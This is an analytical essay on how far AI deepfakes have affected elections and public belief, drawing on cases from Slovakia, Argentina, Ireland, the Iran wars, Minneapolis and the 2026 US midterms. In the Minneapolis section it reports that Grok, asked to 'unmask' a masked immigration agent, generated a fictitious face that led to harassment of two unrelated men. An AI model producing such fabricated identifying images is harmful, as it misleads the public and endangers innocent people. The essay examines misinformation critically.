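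De Nadal and Jančárik give more weight to conditions that long predated the recording. Websites and social media accounts had promoted pro-Kremlin stories in Slovakia since at least 2010, and almost four in five Slovaks saw Russia as a traditional Slavic brother. Sympathy for Russia fell after the invasion of Ukraine but recovered before the election, as energy problems and the arrival of many refugees produced "Ukraine fatigue". Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed stories about election manipulation.

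These conditions explain why so many people wanted what Fico was offering. They don't rule out a late shift, because they were the same the day before the recording appeared as on election day. It is also hard to predict how they changed the recording's influence. People who already suspected fraud were more likely to believe the recording, but most of them probably weren't going to vote for Šimečka anyway.

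The size of the margin is a stronger objection. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so the recording would have had to move some 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to account for the gap. That is more than half of the known views, even if every view came from a different person. The view count is incomplete because the recording also circulated by email and in private messages. De Nadal and Jančárik also warn against dismissing misinformation just because its visible audience is small. Still, the uncounted audience would have had to be very large, very persuadable, or both.

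Even a small effect, such as bringing out a few thousand extra nationalist voters, could have helped to decide who governed. Slovakia elects its parliament by proportional representation, and Fico needed the Slovak National Party for his majority. That party cleared the 5% threshold by less than one percentage point. Nobody has shown that the recording had this effect, but it is more plausible than the recording changing the outcome by making voters desert Šimečka en masse.

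The recording might also have damaged trust in the election itself. *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, from the fact-checking network CEDMO, reports that 53% of Slovaks thought the vote could be manipulated. However, politicians had been making that claim since the spring, and every relevant party accepted the result, including the far-right Republika, which narrowly missed entering parliament. The party accused of rigging the vote had lost, so the accusation was of little use to anyone. If Šimečka had won, the same recording might have become the main evidence in a campaign to overturn his victory.

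Nobody has established who made the recording. On the day it appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of interfering in the election, but a Slovak interior ministry official said there was no proof of a connection. According to CEDMO, police at first found the recording too unconvincing to justify a criminal investigation. They later closed the case because they couldn't trace the author, but a prosecutor ordered them to reopen it.

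The politicians who spread the recording mattered at least as much as the software. Harabin and Marček already had audiences that trusted them, much as Kramer already had a voter list. De Nadal and Jančárik see this as a counterpart to the liar's dividend, in which a politician can present a fake as genuine and later claim to have believed it.

### False withdrawals in Buenos Aires and Ireland

A fake recording of a secret conversation takes time to disprove. Two fakes in 2025 instead claimed that a candidate had dropped out, which anyone could check within minutes.

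The first appeared on the night of 17 May, hours before Buenos Aires elected part of its city legislature. It showed Mauricio Macri, a former president of Argentina, withdrawing his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, and telling people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the spokesman of President Javier Milei. The party complained to the city's electoral tribunal at 10:57 pm. The resulting order, *Jarvis, Ezequiel Edgardo sobre causas electorales* (Tribunal Electoral de la Ciudad de Buenos Aires, 2025), identifies nine accounts on X that had posted the video. The judges finished signing the order just before 3 am and gave X two hours from notification to delete the posts. The party itself had to deliver the order to X.

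Macri had already denied the video on his own account. *From ‘Caputito’ to ‘Fat Dan’* (2025), an opinion column in the Buenos Aires Times, reports that Milei shared it and afterwards said "it was clear it was a joke". The paper's news report, *Milei, Macri exchange insults as fake AI video angers PRO* (2025), calls the clip low-quality.

The size of the Macri deepfake's audience is uncertain. Opposition deputies who wanted to ban such fakes cited more than 14 million views in their bill, *Prevención contra la desinformación electoral con inteligencia artificial* (2025). UADE, an Argentine university, puts the audience of some of that year's political deepfakes, including Macri's, at "more than 500,000". The city has only about three million voters, so if the deputies are right, most of the views were repeats or came from people who couldn't vote in the contest.

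Euronews (2025) reported that Adorni won with about 30%, ahead of the Peronist Leandro Santoro with 27% and Lospennato with 15.9%. Of all the election fakes in this section, this one had the best chance of changing who came first, because its message was that Lospennato's supporters should switch to Adorni, who won by under three points. To account for his whole lead, it would have had to move about one in seven of her intended voters overnight, while Macri was denying it and her name was still on the ballot. The deputies acknowledge in their own bill that nobody knows how many people changed their vote.

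Critics had expected a backlash against Milei's party, but it never came. Someone tried again in October, before the national legislative elections. La Nación's *Elecciones legislativas* describes a fake, made from one of Macri's 2015 campaign advertisements, that showed him endorsing a rival of the alliance between his party and Milei's.

The Irish fake appeared the same month, in the last week of the presidential campaign. It imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, in which an AI version of a well-known newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. A fake Connolly confirmed it, and a supporter in the crowd cried "No, Catherine". A fake correspondent then said that Friday's vote was cancelled and that her rival Heather Humphreys would win automatically.

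According to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025), the video was on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views and nearly 200 shares. Meta removed the account behind it two days before the vote, after a newspaper contacted the company. The Irish Post reports nearly 200,000 views, apparently the total for several fake videos.

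Connolly won with about 63% of first-preference votes. A poll the week before had put her on 38%, with Humphreys on 20% and 18% undecided. As with Biden's win in New Hampshire, the fake clearly didn't change the winner, but it may have had a small effect on turnout.

All three fakes appeared at what Chesney and Citron call a "decisional chokepoint", but the rebuttals came within hours. They may not have reached everyone who had seen the fakes, such as people who stopped looking at the news after the first shock.

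### Wars in Iran

The fakes with the largest audiences have had little to do with elections. When Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, social media filled with fake scenes of Iranian missiles destroying Israeli targets. *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, by the BBC's fact-checking team, BBC Verify, found that the three most viewed fake videos had more than 100 million views combined. One AI-generated image of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million views.

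Some of the most successful fakes did not use generative AI. A clip that appeared to show an Israeli F-35 being shot down, which had 21.1 million views on TikTok, came from a flight-simulator game. Some old footage from other conflicts also passed 20 million views. Fakes made without AI could therefore reach about as many people as AI-generated ones, so it is hard to tell from any single post how much AI added to its reach. AI probably added more to the total reach of fakes, because it lets people make as many new scenes as they want.

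The volume was greater still after the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Within about a week, BBC Verify reported that AI-generated videos and satellite images of the war had drawn hundreds of millions of views. One video of strikes on Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, and another of Dubai's Burj Khalifa in flames had tens of millions of views. One of the team's journalists said the war might already have set a record for viral AI fakes in a conflict, according to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*. The New York Times later counted more than 110 different fakes from the first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*.

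Much of this material had a commercial purpose. X pays some users whose posts attract large audiences, and its head of product said that 99% of the accounts spreading such videos were trying to earn money this way. A researcher quoted by BBC Verify estimated the rate at $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. At that rate, 27 million views would bring in only about $220 to $320, so the business depends on posting many fakes cheaply. The maker gets paid whether or not viewers believe the video, so a high view count may show only that it was exciting to watch.

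States also used fakes, and presumably did want people to believe them. The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, shared a satellite image that seemed to show heavy damage to the US Navy's base in Bahrain. Iran had struck the base, but someone had made the image with a Google AI tool, apparently from a satellite photograph taken a year earlier. Three parked vehicles were in exactly the same places in both images.

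The evidence on whether people believed the videos is thin and somewhat contradictory. Many users asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether a video was real, which suggests they had doubts. Grok often misidentified fake videos as real, so asking may have left some users more convinced.

Genuine photographs were also dismissed as old or fake. According to EBU, after an attack on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed at least 168 people, Grok kept misidentifying a genuine photograph of the destruction as old for hours, and users accused news organisations of publishing a fake. EDMO's *The first AI war* describes people dismissing real photographs from Tehran as fake in June 2025, before AI-generated scenes of that war became common.

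### Breaking news in the United States

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. For some hours there were few real pictures, and people shared fake ones instead. Euronews (2026) reported that a fake photograph of Maduro in white pyjamas on a military plane drew more than 4.6 million views. NewsGuard, a company that monitors misinformation, found seven fabricated or misrepresented items that together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days, according to *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro's capture* in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard.

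Maduro was in American custody, so most people who believed these pictures were not misled about the main event. A conservative activist posted an AI-generated image of soldiers in fatigues holding his arms, which Facebook users shared 14,000 times, but only the details were false. Videos of weeping Venezuelans thanking President Trump were more misleading. *After Nicolás Maduro’s capture, AI-generated images and videos go viral* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that one had 5.3 million views on X. The German broadcaster DW debunked a similar video with more than 4.5 million views on Instagram and quoted a source who said that people in Venezuela were too frightened to protest or celebrate. Someone who believed the videos could have misjudged whether Venezuelans supported the operation.

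Four days later a masked federal immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok to "unmask" him, and it generated a fictitious face. The picture spread with the name Steve Grove, which belonged to two men with no connection to the shooting. One owned a gun shop in Missouri and woke to find his Facebook page under attack, and the other was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) identifies the real agent as Jonathan Ross.

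This is the clearest case here of a viral fake with a traceable consequence, since strangers believed something false and acted on it. AI's contribution is harder to determine. The face came from Grok, but NPR couldn't establish where the name came from, and it was the name that led people to the two men, so a rumour with no picture might have had the same effect.

Later that month agents in Minneapolis killed Alex Pretti, an intensive-care nurse. Someone used AI to sharpen a blurred frame of a bystander's video, and in the resulting image one agent had no head. The error didn't stop Senator Dick Durbin from displaying the image in a speech on the Senate floor, as The Peninsula reported. But the shooting was real, and clearer evidence of it was already public. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* (2026) also reports that the White House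 altered a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong to make her appear to be crying during her arrest.

### The case for the viral model

These events offer considerable support for the view that the viral model has been confirmed. Deepfakes now reach audiences as large as forecasters feared, and more quickly than fact-checkers can respond. Political operators have released them in the last days or hours of a campaign. A former minister in Slovakia and a serving president in Argentina shared them, which gave them more credibility than an anonymous account would have. In Minneapolis, people acted on what they saw. In a close election, a fake could change the result by swaying only a few voters.

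But the evidence for each of these points comes from a different case, and no single case shows that a fake reached a large audience, was believed, and changed votes. The war videos had enormous reach, but nobody measured how many viewers believed them. In Minneapolis, people did believe a falsehood, and it harmed two individuals. The Slovak and Argentine fakes were aimed at voters, but the evidence consists of view counts and election results, which can't separate a fake's effect from everything else in the campaign.

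Researchers could have gathered part of the missing evidence by asking a panel of Slovak voters about their intentions before the recording appeared, then asking the same people after the election whether they had heard it, whether they believed it and how they voted. The recording's effect would still have been hard to isolate, because Harabin's followers were more likely both to hear it and to vote against Šimečka. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees a fake, but they can't reproduce the last two days of a real campaign.

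Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Minnesota Star Tribune that state propagandists don't need people to believe a lie and only have to "muddy the waters". The false accusations about the Minab photograph fit that description. If Farid is right, viral fakes could do harm by increasing distrust, even if they change no votes. But general distrust has many causes, and to blame deepfakes for it, researchers would need to show that it grew more among people who had seen them.

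## The 2024 elections: counting the deepfakes

The Slovak, Argentine and Irish fakes became famous because they were unusual, so they are poor evidence of how often deepfakes appear in an ordinary election. A count across many elections is better evidence, and 2024 was the first chance to make a large one. More than 60 countries, with about 49% of the world's population, were due to hold national elections that year, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Spitting Images*, an online map of election deepfakes.

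Generative AI platforms had been on the market for little more than a year when the 2024 election cycle began, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*. A study of South Africa's election, quoted by Simon and Altay (2025) in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, found only a handful of AI fakes, mostly poor videos that viewers could easily recognise. The 2024 elections tested only the tools available that year, so a low count is weaker evidence about elections in which people have better software.

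### An audit of 78 cases

The best-known count is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an audit by Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined every entry in WIRED magazine's database of known uses of AI to create political content during the 2024 elections worldwide.

For each of the 78 entries, they judged whether the person using AI had meant to deceive. A fake that showed a candidate saying something they had never said counted as deceptive. Parody, a campaign's open use of AI, and a chatbot's wrong answer to a sincere question did not.

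They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Campaigning was the most common non-deceptive use. In 19 of the 22 campaign cases, the apparent aim was to improve the material rather than mislead voters. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to read his typed messages to voters. In Venezuela, journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retaliation.

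Kapoor and Narayanan first wrote that most of the AI use was not deceptive, then corrected this to half. They added that four of the cases were financial scams using deepfakes of politicians. Without those, 39 of 74 cases (53%) were not deceptive, which leaves 35 deceptive political cases from a year of elections around the world. Kapoor and Narayanan treated the scams as a separate problem and accepted that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. Their conclusion that AI changes little applies only to political falsehoods.

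Coding the cases required some guesswork about what each maker intended. President Milei called the 2025 fake of Mauricio Macri an obvious joke, while Macri's party treated it as election fraud, and a coder would have had to choose between the two views. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a wave of political misinformation, so they were judging evidence about their own forecast. But even if they had classified all 78 cases as deceptive, the total would be small.

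### What the fakes would have cost without AI

Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to feature a hired actor and no AI.

In August 2024, Donald Trump shared pictures that suggested the singer Taylor Swift and her fans supported him. Someone could have made the supposed endorsement without AI by adding text to an existing photograph of Swift, and a campaign could have produced the pictures of fans by handing out free "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts at a rally. Two of the pictures Trump shared were genuine photographs of a supporter who liked Swift's music.

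The estimate is good evidence that AI added little to any single political fake, but weaker evidence about its effect on the number of fakes. Without AI, a hundred different fakes at $300 each would cost $30,000, which an amateur could not afford. AI also saves time, which matters more than a few hundred dollars on the night before a vote.

Fact-checkers' records also suggest that people making deceptive political content had little need for AI. In the United States, the News Literacy Project, an educational organisation, found that cheap fakes were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the election misinformation it documented. In Bangladesh they were more than 20 times as common. In India, someone edited a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi saying that Prime Minister Narendra Modi would not win, cutting the word "not" so that Gandhi seemed to predict Modi's victory.

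These ratios compare numbers of items, not views, and they depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could identify. They may also change without any change in harm. Simon and Altay expect AI to replace some crude edits as it becomes the easier method. If a propagandist who once slowed down a video now generates one, the ratio falls, but voters see no more deception than before.

### Why other counts are higher

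Other researchers found many more cases, mainly because they counted different things. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body based in Switzerland, lists 215 incidents in *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), nearly three times as many as WIRED's database.

| Database | What it includes | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| WIRED, as audited by Kapoor and Narayanan | Known uses of AI to create political content in 2024 elections | 78 |
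| German Marshall Fund | Election-related AI audio, images and video since September 2023, with one entry for a whole campaign of similar fakes | 133 |
| IPIE | All reported political uses of generative AI in the 50 countries with competitive national elections, including voter targeting | 215 |

IPIE (2025) described 69% of its incidents as having a harmful role in the election, while Kapoor and Narayanan's audit found that half of its cases were not deceptive. These findings are compatible because Kapoor and Narayanan judged the maker's intention, while IPIE recorded how media reports portrayed each incident. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date, for example, does harm without any intent to deceive. Journalists also have more reason to report a malicious fake than a translated campaign speech, which would push up IPIE's harmful share.

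People who cite the larger number sometimes leave out its definition. CIVICUS describes all 215 incidents as deepfake disinformation, even though it also reports that 38% of those involving national parties and candidates were beneficial. Linzer (2025), in *Adaptation and Innovation*, writes of "hundreds of ways" people used generative AI in the 2024 elections. Her examples include the Venezuelan avatars and a deepfake of President Biden threatening South Africa with sanctions if the governing party won.

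Counts of affected countries also vary. TechInformed reported in 2024 that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023. Diari Catalunya's *Malicious AI use in elections affects almost half of the world's countries* covers a later study by an observatory at the University of Girona. A single fake can put a country on such a list, so the list may grow quickly even if most voters never see a fake.

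### How much of it voters saw

The share of content that used AI is more informative than the number of incidents, and in 2024 it was low wherever researchers measured it. Simon and Altay cite several figures. In India, researchers collected two million WhatsApp messages and found AI-generated content in fewer than two dozen of the 1,858 that had gone viral, about 1%. Meta reported that AI accounted for less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms during major elections. The fact-checking organisation Logically Facts reported that 1.35% of its 1,695 checks, or about 23, involved AI-generated content.

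The Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases in the British general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. It described the volumes in the American campaign as "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate", in a report quoted by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, Stockwell told the British Parliament in January 2025 that there was no conclusive evidence of a meaningful effect on any 2024 result. His two main reasons were that misleading AI content was much less common than other misleading content, such as false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

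Most of these figures count only the fakes that somebody noticed. For *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) instead ran an automatic detector on 187,778 posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. The detector classified 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, far more than the press could have reported. Most were benign or had nothing to do with politics, and the harmful ones received only 0.1% of all views on X.

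Detectors make mistakes, and if this one wrongly flagged 2% of real images (a hypothetical rate), about a third of the images it labeled deepfakes would be real. The study also left out Facebook, where scammers were running ads with deepfakes of Mark Carney during the same campaign. Still, the study shows that AI images can be fairly common in an election while the harmful ones reach few people.

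### Demand and distribution

Kapoor and Narayanan explain the small effect in terms of supply and demand. AI makes political falsehoods easier to produce, but their influence was never limited by a short supply. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they are less critical of those claims. Someone who agrees with a fake's message will accept a crude version, while even a perfect one will rarely convince an opponent. Additional fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

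Distribution also limits a deepfake's influence, because AI doesn't make it cheaper to reach people. Simon and Altay call this the main bottleneck, since voters in a campaign already receive more messages than they can take in. They add that people judge a video largely by who shares it. A poor smartphone clip broadcast by the BBC will have far more influence than a flawless one from an unknown account, and AI can do little to make people trust that account.

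Even messages that reach voters seldom change whom they vote for. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, a campaign showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. The effect was minimal, even though the voters had far more exposure to these advertisements than most deepfakes get.

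Demand explains less when a fake isn't meant to change anyone's opinion. The New Hampshire robocall and the fake withdrawal announcements in Buenos Aires and Ireland targeted a candidate's own supporters, who didn't want the message but had reason to trust the person who seemed to deliver it. Kapoor and Narayanan say their claim fits best in polarised countries with close races, where the parties are about equally able to reach voters. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where voters have little other information.

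Realism may matter more than either analysis suggests. In the Canadian study, realistic fabricated images were less common than other deepfakes but drew more engagement. This is some evidence that more realistic fakes spread further, though it doesn't show that viewers believed them or changed their votes.

### Law and reputation

*Generative Propaganda* (Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. It draws on interviews with 72 people in Taiwan and India, both of which held national elections in 2024. The Taiwanese participants worked to counter manipulation, in roles such as fact-checker, journalist and official. The Indian participants also included people who make political content, including influencers, consultants and advertisers.

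The Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, with cartoonish pictures or visible labels, because they wanted to persuade rather than deceive. One consultant said viewers who understood the message didn't care whether the image was real. Openness also protected creators from prosecution and damage to their careers. The founder of a social media marketing firm said if the industry caught him doing something shady, "I won't get work afterward". The head of an AI company temporarily stopped making deepfakes after a fake video of the actress Rashmika Mandanna caused a national scandal, and later put visible watermarks on his work.

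Daepp and colleagues argue that quality, cost and distribution explain much less. Skilled users avoided the restrictions on commercial models by running open-source ones on their own computers. Campaigns could buy distribution by hiring influencers, paying for posts or messaging voters directly. When the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs began charging $1 a month, Indian fact-checkers saw its use for voice clones fall. Almost any political operator could have afforded a dollar, but paying it linked the user to an identifiable account.

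This explanation also accounts for the spread of scams and sexual deepfakes, which used similar software in the same countries. Scammers are already breaking the law and have no public reputation to protect, so using AI adds little legal or reputational risk. Daepp and colleagues suggest that an unconvincing fake may even help a scammer, because sceptical people leave early and waste less of the scammer's time. A political deepfake adds more legal and reputational risk for its maker and has to persuade far more people.

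IPIE's data fit this account fairly well. Foreign actors were behind 20% of the incidents, and CIVICUS reports that all of these were malign. Parties and candidates, who have reputations to protect, by contrast had a substantial share of beneficial uses. Another 46% of incidents had no known source. Law and reputation therefore offer little protection against those behind as many as two-thirds of the incidents.

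The interviews are biased because creators who agree to talk to researchers are probably more careful than average and have reason to present themselves as law-abiding. Anonymous operators are the hardest to interview and have the least to fear from the law. Daepp and colleagues also did not interview any creators in Taiwan, so the evidence about creators' motives comes only from India.

How far the 2024 result applies to later elections depends on which explanation is right. If demand is the main limit, better software should change little. If the main limits are law and reputation, much depends on whether governments enforce the rules and can identify offenders. The Munich Security Conference also credited technological shortcomings, along with voter scepticism, company policies and regulation. Technological shortcomings are the least likely of all these limits to last, and the conference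 warned that "peak AI" disruption was still to come.

### What the counts leave out

Critics of the reassuring findings point out that the databases have large gaps. The German Marshall Fund's map includes only cases that drew attention from the press, experts or fact-checkers, and relies mainly on English-language media. CIVICUS notes that countries with few or no recorded incidents may simply have had less news coverage or fewer people online. The German Council on Foreign Relations tried to count incidents in six countries and found that campaigns often have no incentive to disclose their use of AI. The Brennan Center's *Gauging the AI Threat to Free and Fair Elections* adds that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp limit outside scrutiny.

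The Indian WhatsApp study partly answers this objection, since it examined messages that public databases would miss and still found little AI-generated content. But it covers only one country and only messages that had gone viral. Someone would probably have noticed a fake seen by millions of people, even in a small language, but a private message to a few thousand voters might have gone unnoticed. The counts are therefore better evidence against widespread deepfakes than against targeted ones.

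A count of deepfakes also can't measure their influence. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that good policy is extremely hard to develop without a way to measure what the technology has materially changed. Simon and Altay reply that if AI had swayed many voters, it would have left traces, such as unexplained gaps between polls and results. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

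That seems right, but polls often miss by a few points for ordinary reasons, so they could not reveal whether a deepfake shifted the vote by half a point in a close race. Commentators made the opposite mistake after the Slovak election, when they attributed an ordinary polling error to a deepfake.

Slow damage to trust would be harder still to detect. The Brennan Center says that deepfakes are already eroding confidence in elections, and notes that the extent of foreign interference in the 2016 American election became clear only years later. IFES, an organisation that supports election authorities, likewise warns in *Brave New Ballot* that AI can harm democracy without changing who wins. Simon and Altay found little evidence of widespread new doubt about information in general, and suggest that people may turn more to sources they already trust. Neither side has the long-running surveys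 that could settle the matter, and the Brennan Center acknowledges that these effects are difficult to measure.

The evidence of harm to individuals is better. Stockwell told Parliament that makers of pornographic deepfakes had targeted female British politicians, many of whom said they felt distressed or sick. He also described a candidate whom people wrongly accused of not existing because his profile picture looked AI-edited. The candidate received online abuse, although nobody had made a deepfake of him.

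## The 2026 US midterms: $187 million of AI-made advertising

Most makers of political fakes in 2024 had mediocre software and no cheap way to reach voters. By the US midterms of November 2026, video models had improved greatly, and the biggest users of AI were campaigns and their allies, who could pay to put the results on television and in people's feeds. The midterms are therefore a better test than 2024 of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that demand limits political falsehoods more than supply does.

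Deck (2026) reported that political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 election cycle. Deck also reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

### Who counted, and what they counted

Deck credits the figures to Loreben Tuquero, a journalist at the journalism institute Poynter, but doesn't say who did the counting. It was probably the Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks American political advertising. The $187 million total fits the project's earlier counts, which began with *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) and rose quickly. The project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026). The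 new total is at least 3,700 times that.

| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending | Ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 31% |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 27% |

Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counts an ad as using AI if it has an AI disclaimer, if the press or the ad-tracking company AdImpact has reported AI content in it, or if the project's coders suspect AI and the team confirms it. AdImpact estimates how much the sponsor spent running the ad.

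The $187 million is therefore mostly the cost of showing the ads, however little AI contributed to them. By October the average was about $620,000 per ad, and an ad with a two-second AI-generated handshake would count in full, so the figure overstates how much was spent on deceiving voters. The project also misses many ads that used AI. Michael Franz, one of its directors, said in May that it catches "the obvious deepfakes" but not subtler uses, so the total for ads that used AI is higher than $187 million.

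Some of the growth reflects better counting. The coders had only just started work in May, so some ads in the September total may have been running for months. But 20 of the first 33 ads had appeared since the beginning of April, so campaigns were also using more AI.

The 3,000-fold increase depends heavily on the tiny figure for 2024. Adding just one overlooked $50,000 ad to that year's total would more than halve the ratio. The project may well have missed some ads, because it described its AI tracking as new in May 2026. It also counts only paid advertising, which excludes several of the best-known fakes of 2024, such as the New Hampshire robocall and the pictures of Taylor Swift's supposed endorsement. AI's share of all campaign advertising is easier to interpret. It was less than 2% of the total, which AdImpact put at more than $10 billion in late October, as Dale Leal (2026) reported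 in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*.

Deck's 90% is probably a share of spending, although the item gives it as a share of ads. In October, Republican sponsors accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending. For their share of ads to reach 90% by election day, the project would have had to find almost 200 more ads in about three weeks, all of them Republican. It had added only 56 in the previous five weeks.

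Republicans were also spending more on advertising in general, but this explains only part of the gap. They accounted for about 58% of spending in Senate races between 28 September and 11 October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Travis Ridout, another of the project's directors, also expects Republican voters to react neutrally or favourably to an AI ad, because Republican leaders such as President Trump have openly supported the AI industry (interview in Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

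### The missing labels

More than 70% of the 220 ads in the October count had no AI disclaimer. Thirty states require one in some form, but federal law does not. In September, ads without a disclaimer made up 69% of the ads but 78% of the spending, so they probably made up more than 69% of what voters saw.

The share of identified ads with a disclaimer fell from 48% to 27% in under five months, but this may reflect how the project found the ads rather than campaigns becoming more secretive. One of its main methods was to search for disclaimers, so the first count favoured labelled ads. Coders then watched more footage and found more ads without labels. Most of the ads they haven't found are presumably unlabelled too, so the true share without a disclaimer is probably higher than the count suggests.

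A missing label does not make an ad deceptive, and a label does not make it honest. Much depends on what the AI depicts.

### From handshakes to invented speech

Some campaigns used AI instead of stock footage. A viewer who mistakes an AI-generated handshake for a real one does not form a false belief about a candidate.

Other ads put opponents in scenes that never happened. Republican campaigns used AI to show their opponents with Hillary Clinton or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026). In the race for governor of Maine, an ad showed a Republican candidate holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back. Campaigns could make such composite photographs long before AI, but a video of two people together looks more like a record of a real meeting.

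Some scenes were too silly for most viewers to take literally. In the Republican Senate primary in Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton attacked Senator John Cornyn with a video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic member of Congress. The Texas Tribune (2026) noted an AI disclaimer at the end, unnatural movements, and faceless people in the background. In the statement the paper quoted, Crockett's campaign answered the video's criticism, as it might have answered a cartoon's, by defending her record of working with Republicans, which it called "something that most voters appreciate".

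Invented speech is more troubling because viewers may not be able to tell which words are the candidate's own. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad about James Talarico, a Democratic state representative running for the Senate in Texas. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an AI-generated Talarico beaming in front of a Texas flag. The fake Talarico recites a line about "radicalised white men" and domestic terrorism, then adds, "So true. So true."

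The ad used real posts that Talarico had written on X, but he never filmed himself reading them. A critic quoted by KEYT, a California television station, argued that seeing a candidate read the posts "lands differently" and that people could reasonably call the ad deceptive. That seems right, because the video made Talarico appear to be proudly repeating the posts in the middle of a campaign, while the posts themselves show only that he once wrote them.

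The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) found in June that campaigns used AI almost exclusively to attack opponents. That may exaggerate the pattern, since reporters are much more likely to notice conspicuous fakes, such as a senator dancing, than mundane ones, such as a handshake.

### The Talarico deepfakes

Paxton beat Cornyn in a run-off on 26 May and faced Talarico in the general election. By early September, Paxton's campaign had released the best-known deepfake of the midterms, in which Talarico sits at a desk and appears to rewrite the Book of Genesis. "In the beginning," he says, "God was nonbinary," and in his version God then creates six genders. According to Dale Leal, Talarico starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. After 20 seconds, a notice at the bottom of the screen discloses that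 AI generated some of the video.

Rogelberg calls the monologue fabricated, while Dale Leal reports that it quotes real remarks by Talarico. Both can be correct, because the campaign evidently worked old remarks into a speech he never gave. Few viewers probably believed that he rewrote the Bible on camera, but they could easily have been wrong about which phrases were his. The notice referred to "certain video content" and did not identify the invented words.

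Talarico responded that he had tried to ban political deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading". Texas bans them only in the last 30 days before an election. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) had already covered this one on 9 September, almost eight weeks before the vote.

It is unclear how many people saw the Genesis video. Paxton's campaign spent almost no money on ads between 8 and 27 September, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026), so the video probably spread through free sharing and news coverage, much as the Slovak and Argentine fakes did.

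Better information is available about six earlier deepfakes of Talarico, which the conservative group Citizens for Sanity posted in June. In one he wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about changing children's gender. In another he is a dishevelled street preacher, and a woman hurries her children past him. Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, found that the ads had drawn about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by 22 June. An impression is one appearance on a screen, so the ads reached fewer people than that, and some of those people presumably lived outside Texas.

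The group "proudly leaked" that it was spending a six-figure sum on the Sound of Music ad, according to The Bulwark, an American political news site. Any six-figure sum is less than half a percent of the $208 million that advertisers spent on the race between 8 September and 11 October.

The song falsely implied that Talarico supported changing the gender of "all your offspring", although he had said in an interview that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another ad showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for a group of armed, tattooed men. Talarico had said that the border should have a welcome mat, but he had also said it should have "a lock on the door".

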